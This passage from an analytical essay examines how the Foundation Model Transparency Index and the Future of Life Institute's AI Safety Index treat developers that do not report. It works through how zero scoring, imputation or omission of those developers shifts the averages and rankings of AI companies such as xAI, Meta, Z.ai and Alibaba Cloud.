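| The nine that stayed, 2024 scores | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The nine that stayed, 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 scored in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Changes in the list of developers account for about 11 of the 17 points by which the average fell. The five developers that left had averaged 62.6, helped by the joint report from BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which scored 85, the highest of 2024. The four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 and lowered the final average by 8.5 points, half of the total fall.

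This half of the fall doesn't show that any company became less open. The 2024 average may have overstated the industry's openness because the team scored only companies willing to report, in which case the lower 2025 figure partly corrects that omission. But the omission can't explain the whole fall. Even if all five missing developers had been included with scores of zero, the 2024 average would have been about two points higher than the 2025 average.

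The changes also varied widely around the nine companies' average loss of six points. Seven lost points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16. The eight companies other than IBM lost almost 11 points on average. The median change across all nine was a loss of six.

If the team had kept its 2024 rule and scored only the seven companies that submitted reports in 2025, the average would have been 54.1, and the team would have announced a fall of about four points instead of 17. Those seven companies had averaged 56.0 the year before, so their average fell by less than two points.

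The treatment of companies that didn't report therefore greatly affects the headline figure, but 54 would not have been a better measure of the industry because it would have excluded Mistral, whose score fell the most, and Anthropic, one of the most important developers. The treatment also doesn't explain why five of the seven companies that reported in both years lost points.

Some of those losses came from harder questions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and only nine were unchanged. In earlier editions a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The average score in the capabilities section fell from 89% to 40%, although 12 of the 13 companies still published test results on what their models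 could do.

The questions on computing power changed much less, but the average score on them still fell from 51% to 26%. Neither comparison is a clean measurement, because the groups of companies differ in both. Together they suggest that stricter questions lowered the scores and that companies also disclosed less.

Wan and colleagues found direct evidence that some companies disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (the short pieces a model divides text into). Meta still disclosed the kind of chips it had used but no longer the number. Finding out how much of the six-point fall came from such changes rather than from the new indicators would require scoring the 2025 reports against the old indicators as well.

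Wan and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their paper, listing the different indicators, companies, reporting methods and flagship models as possible causes of the fall. They write that the total suggests a decline across the industry, but that the individual scores are more complicated.

Four members of the team were less careful in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It reports the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 and briefly notes that the criteria had changed. It also mentions that four companies were new to the index and that all of them scored in the bottom half, but it doesn't connect this with the fall, half of which came from adding them.

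## How the choice of treatment changes the rankings

Dropping companies that don't answer the survey can change an index's average by many points, but most readers look at the rankings. Zero scoring, imputation and omission can each affect those too, which is easiest to see in a hypothetical example.

### An invented case

Suppose an index has six equally weighted indicators, each scored from 0 to 4, and one of them is the size of a company's safety team. Firm A reports a small team, which scores 1, and averages 2.4 on the other five indicators. Firm B withholds its team size and averages 2.5 on the other five.

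A's score is (5 × 2.4 + 1) ÷ 6, or 2.17, whatever the scorer does about blanks. B's score depends on the treatment.

| Treatment of B's blank | Firm A | Firm B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero scoring | 2.17 | 2.08 | A |
| Imputing 1.5 | 2.17 | 2.33 | B |
| Omission | 2.17 | 2.50 | B |

Omission is the most generous to B because it has the same effect as filling the blank with B's own average of 2.5.

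The order flips where the two totals are equal. A has 13 points in total and B has 12.5 plus whatever the scorer enters for the blank, so the flip comes at 0.5. In general, suppose there are *k* indicators, A averages *a* on the ones both firms answered and scores *x* on the last, and B averages *b* and leaves the last one blank. B moves ahead when the scorer enters more than

$$v^*=x-(k-1)(b-a)$$

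The order is right if B's estimated score for headcount is on the same side of 0.5 as the score its real headcount would have earned, even if the estimate is inaccurate. If B's team is so small that it would have earned 0.2, zero scoring gives the right order and the other two treatments give the wrong one. If it would have earned 2, the reverse is true.

The choice of treatment affects the ranking only when the firms' other scores are close. If B averaged 2.7 on the other five indicators, the formula would give −0.5, and B would be ahead even with a zero. The choice also makes no difference if neither firm answers and the scorer treats them alike, because B then leads under all three methods.

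### Close scores at the bottom, wide gaps at the top

In FLI's index, if every reviewer changes a company's grade in one of the six domains by one step, the company's overall score moves by 0.05 to 0.12. This can change the order of two companies only if their scores are about that close.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ranked xAI fifth with a score of 0.75 and Meta last with 0.65. xAI had answered the survey, while Meta had only sent links. FLI may have deducted points for this in one domain, where Meta scored 0. If it did, and did not let scores fall below zero, removing the deduction would raise Meta's domain score by at most the amount deducted. If that amount was 0.3 points, Meta would gain at most 0.05 overall and stay last. If it was a full point, Meta could gain up to 0.17 overall and pass xAI.

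To pass xAI, Meta would have needed a domain score above 0.6 before the deduction, close to a D- from every reviewer. Such a score seems doubtful because reviewers criticised Meta's lobbying and its leaders' repeated dismissal of extreme risks. xAI had more to lose by not answering the survey, since a full-point deduction would have lowered its score to 0.58 and put it behind Meta.

FLI abandoned a bonus for smaller companies and wrote that dropping it did not change the ranking. A bonus of a full third of a point would have raised Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from 1.11 to 1.44, ahead of OpenAI on 1.32. FLI's statement is correct if it meant a third of an ordinary grade step, or about 0.1. This is some evidence that the deduction was also an ordinary grade step, although Anthropic's low score in the same domain fits a deduction of a full point better.

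The scores in the lower half were even closer in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put five companies within 0.19 points of one another. FLI had probably dropped the deduction by then, so the next table is hypothetical. It shows where Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud would rank among the eight companies if they had lost a certain number of points for not answering the survey and those points were restored.

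| Company | Published score | Give back 0.05 | Give back 0.12 | Give back 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (answered) | 1.17 (4th) | 1.17 (4th) | 1.17 (5th) | 1.17 (6th) |
| Z.ai (answered) | 1.12 (5th) | 1.12 (6th) | 1.12 (7th) | 1.12 (8th) |
| Meta (silent) | 1.10 (6th) | 1.15 (5th) | 1.22 (4th) | 1.27 (4th) |
| DeepSeek (silent) | 1.02 (7th) | 1.07 (7th) | 1.14 (6th) | 1.19 (5th) |
| Alibaba Cloud (silent) | 0.98 (8th) | 1.03 (8th) | 1.10 (8th) | 1.15 (7th) |

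Changing a grade in one domain by an ordinary step shifts the overall score by 0.05, which is enough to move Meta past Z.ai. Changing it by a full point shifts the overall score by 0.17, which would put Z.ai last.

No plausible treatment of the survey changes the order of the top three companies. In July 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38, OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 0.27, and Google DeepMind led Meta by 0.69. Going from an F to an A+ in an entire domain would add 0.72 to Meta's score, barely enough to close the last gap.

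If reviewers weigh all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A on the indicator for returning the survey adds only 0.4 to a company's domain score and 0.07 to its overall score. In the 2026 ranking, that could change the order of only one pair of neighbouring companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87).

If FLI had added a staffing indicator worth a thirtieth of the overall score in 2026, and had given the same score to all eight companies that reported no headcount, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could have swapped places. Alibaba Cloud would have moved ahead if the companies that didn't report had received about one grade step more than Z.ai earned for its "10+". If they had received zeros, Z.ai would almost certainly have stayed ahead. A much larger weight for staffing could have moved more companies, but the top three would have been hard to change because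 none of them reported a headcount.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is easier to check, because each blank loses a company exactly one point. Without the indicators it called proprietary, Anthropic would have scored 63% in 2025 and stayed fourth, behind AI21 Labs on 66%. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place, and one more answer from either would have broken the tie.

### xAI's fall and Meta's rise

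Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey and Meta started. On the 2026 scorecard, FLI highlights xAI's fall from fourth to seventh and Meta's rise from sixth to fourth. Axios reported these changes and, a few paragraphs later, that xAI had not responded to the survey. Readers could easily infer a connection, although Axios did not make one.

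xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and Meta's rose from 1.10 to 1.32. For December, FLI published domain scores to two decimals. Its results chapter for July gives only letters, but these still allow a rough breakdown. All 48 domain letters in December fit the rule of rounding down, so if FLI used the same rule in July, a D means a score of at least 1.0 and below 1.3. The table shows how much each domain could have contributed to the change in the overall score.

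| Domain | xAI | Effect on xAI's overall score | Meta | Effect on Meta's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.18 to D- | −0.08 to −0.03 | 1.18 to D+ | +0.02 to +0.09 |
| Current Harms | 0.57 to F | −0.10 to +0.02 | 1.33 to D- | −0.11 to −0.06 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 to D | −0.08 to −0.03 | 1.62 to C- | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| Existential Safety | 0.40 to F | −0.07 to +0.05 | 0.33 to F | −0.06 to +0.06 |
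| Governance and Accountability | 1.20 to F | −0.20 to −0.08 | 1.28 to D+ | 0.00 to +0.07 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 to D | −0.20 to −0.15 | 0.85 to D+ | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| **Overall** | **1.17 to 0.65** | **−0.52** | **1.10 to 1.32** | **+0.22** |

Scores for Information Sharing, which contains the survey indicator, changed a lot for both companies. This fits the idea that answering the survey affects scores, but the indicator carries too little weight to explain the changes. Even a drop from an A to an F on it would account for only 0.07 of the 0.52 points xAI lost, or about an eighth.

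Restoring the points xAI lost in Information Sharing would raise its overall score to at most 0.85, which would still leave it seventh, behind Alibaba Cloud. If xAI had kept its December score of 1.17, it would have ranked fifth, because Meta had overtaken it. Missing answers in one domain therefore can't explain xAI's drop from fourth to seventh.

Meta would have risen to fourth in July even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen well below that. Its survey answers may have helped in more than one domain, since they covered outside testing and whistleblowing as well as counting towards Information Sharing. But without its gains in Risk Assessment, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing, Meta would still have scored at least 1.02 and placed fourth.

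### Comparing them with companies that did not switch

DeepSeek ignored the survey both times, yet its score fell from 1.02 to 0.47, slightly more than xAI's did. In the Information Sharing domain, xAI lost between 0.90 and 1.20 points, DeepSeek between 0.74 and 1.04, and Z.ai, which answered both times, between 0.62 and 0.92. If xAI would have fallen as far as Z.ai anyway, not answering lowered its domain score by at most 0.58 points, or about 0.10 overall, and possibly not at all.

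The pattern is similar in Governance and Accountability, where xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all fell from a D to an F. FLI had also kept xAI's earlier whistleblowing answers in the grading sheets for reviewers to use. Those answers may never have earned xAI many points. In December, xAI scored 1.20 in the domain and DeepSeek 1.14, even though FLI noted that xAI had described its whistleblowing arrangements in some detail while DeepSeek disclosed nothing.

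Other companies have also started answering, which allows a slightly broader comparison. The next table uses the Future of Life Institute's published scores from all four editions, including July 2025. As before, it counts a list of links as not answering. The last column shows the average change in the same edition among companies that answered both times or neither time.

| Company | Edition | What changed | Change in score | Average change for the others |
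|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Started answering | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | Started answering | +0.03 | +0.27 |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Started answering | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Meta | July 2026 | Started answering | +0.22 | −0.17 |
| xAI | July 2026 | Stopped answering | −0.52 | −0.17 |

Relative to the others, four of the five companies moved in the direction expected if answering helped, though Google DeepMind did so only slightly. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction.

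The differences are too large to come from the survey indicator alone. OpenAI, Meta and xAI each moved at least 0.35 points relative to the others, more than five times what the indicator would add if it counted for a tenth of its domain. Either reviewers let missing answers affect their grades in several domains, or companies that start answering surveys tend to improve in other ways around the same time.

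The second explanation seems more likely, because much else changed for these companies. DeepSeek has never answered the survey, yet its score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back down to 0.47 within a year, so scores can move this far for other reasons.

### What else changed between December and July

Some of xAI's losses have causes unrelated to the survey. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including no data on whether its model could do AI research. They also criticised its safety framework for not naming anyone with the authority to make decisions. In Current Harms, they cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. That domain can't explain much of the fall, because xAI's score there could drop by at most 0.57 points, which would lower its overall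 score by 0.10.

Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and run more internal and external tests. Reviewers also noticed that it had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. These improvements would probably have raised its score even without a survey response. Its grade in Current Harms fell, and one reviewer pointed to its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding.

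FLI also added two indicators to the index, both in Current Harms. It gave reviewers summaries of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois as background, which may have led some of them to expect more from companies.

The panel changed as well. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left, Robert Trager joined, and the other six reviewers stayed. In December, FLI required at least three reviewers per domain. If a domain had only three, replacing one with someone who grades a full letter lower would reduce its score by 0.33. If that happened in all six domains, the overall score would fall by the same amount, more than half of xAI's drop.

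A generally stricter panel would have lowered every company's score, but the top three lost only 0.01 to 0.07. Most of the decline was among companies that reviewers had less evidence about. The panel may have become less willing to give those companies the benefit of the doubt, but FLI has published nothing that would confirm this.

### Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud

Comparing Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud helps show how much answering the survey affected scores in 2026. Both are Chinese companies that have not published a safety framework, and they received the same letter grade in five of the six domains. Z.ai, which answered the survey, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, scored 0.87.

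Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received different letter grades in only one domain, Governance and Accountability, where Alibaba Cloud received a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai still finished ahead overall, so it must have scored slightly higher across the other five domains combined. That advantage could have come from returning the survey, which Alibaba Cloud did not do. If returning it was worth 0.07, Z.ai would have scored 0.81 without it and finished behind Alibaba Cloud.

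But the grades in Information Sharing suggest that it was worth less. Z.ai was ahead there on three indicators. It returned the survey, it had signed the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and its chief executive had signed FLI's statement on superintelligence. Alibaba Cloud had done none of these. If each indicator counted for a tenth of the domain grade, and Z.ai received an A on each while Alibaba Cloud received an F, Z.ai would have been ahead by 1.2 points. Both companies received a D, so the actual difference was less than 0.3.

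Alibaba Cloud would have needed to score about three full letter grades higher on each of the three indicators on incident reporting, communication about extreme risks, and lobbying to make up the rest. The remaining four indicators, including the one on publishing chatbots' standing instructions, gave neither company an advantage. Z.ai may have received little credit for the Seoul commitments because it hadn't published the framework it promised. Even so, 0.07 is probably too high an estimate of the benefit from returning the survey.

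The order of these two companies means very little in any case, because their overall scores differ by only 0.01. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed one company's grade by one ordinary step, that company's overall score would move by the same amount.

In both December 2025 and July 2026, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, which could suggest that answering raises a company's score. Z.ai was fifth both times, ahead of the best company that did not answer by 0.02 and then by 0.01. A small credit for answering would be enough to produce this division. If FLI left out the companies that did not answer, the order of the other five would stay the same, but Z.ai would go from fifth of nine to last of five.

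### What the confidential grades prevent anyone from calculating

Readers can rarely work out the individual grades from FLI's published averages. xAI's 0.57 in Current Harms in December could come from a C- and two Fs, which would mean one reviewer disagreed strongly with the other two, or from a D, a D- and an F, which would mean all three were fairly close.

Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much reviewers disagreed, or whether a gap of 0.05 between two companies is larger than that disagreement. They also can't tell whether grades changed because the companies changed or because the panel did. FLI could help them tell, without identifying anyone, by publishing the average grades from the six reviewers who served in both editions.

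Even the individual grades wouldn't show how much a missing survey lowered a company's grade, because no reviewer graded the same company both with and without its answers. FLI could ask reviewers to grade the public evidence first and then revise their grades after reading the survey responses. The difference would show how much the answers changed the grades of companies that returned the survey, but the effect for companies that didn't would still be an estimate.
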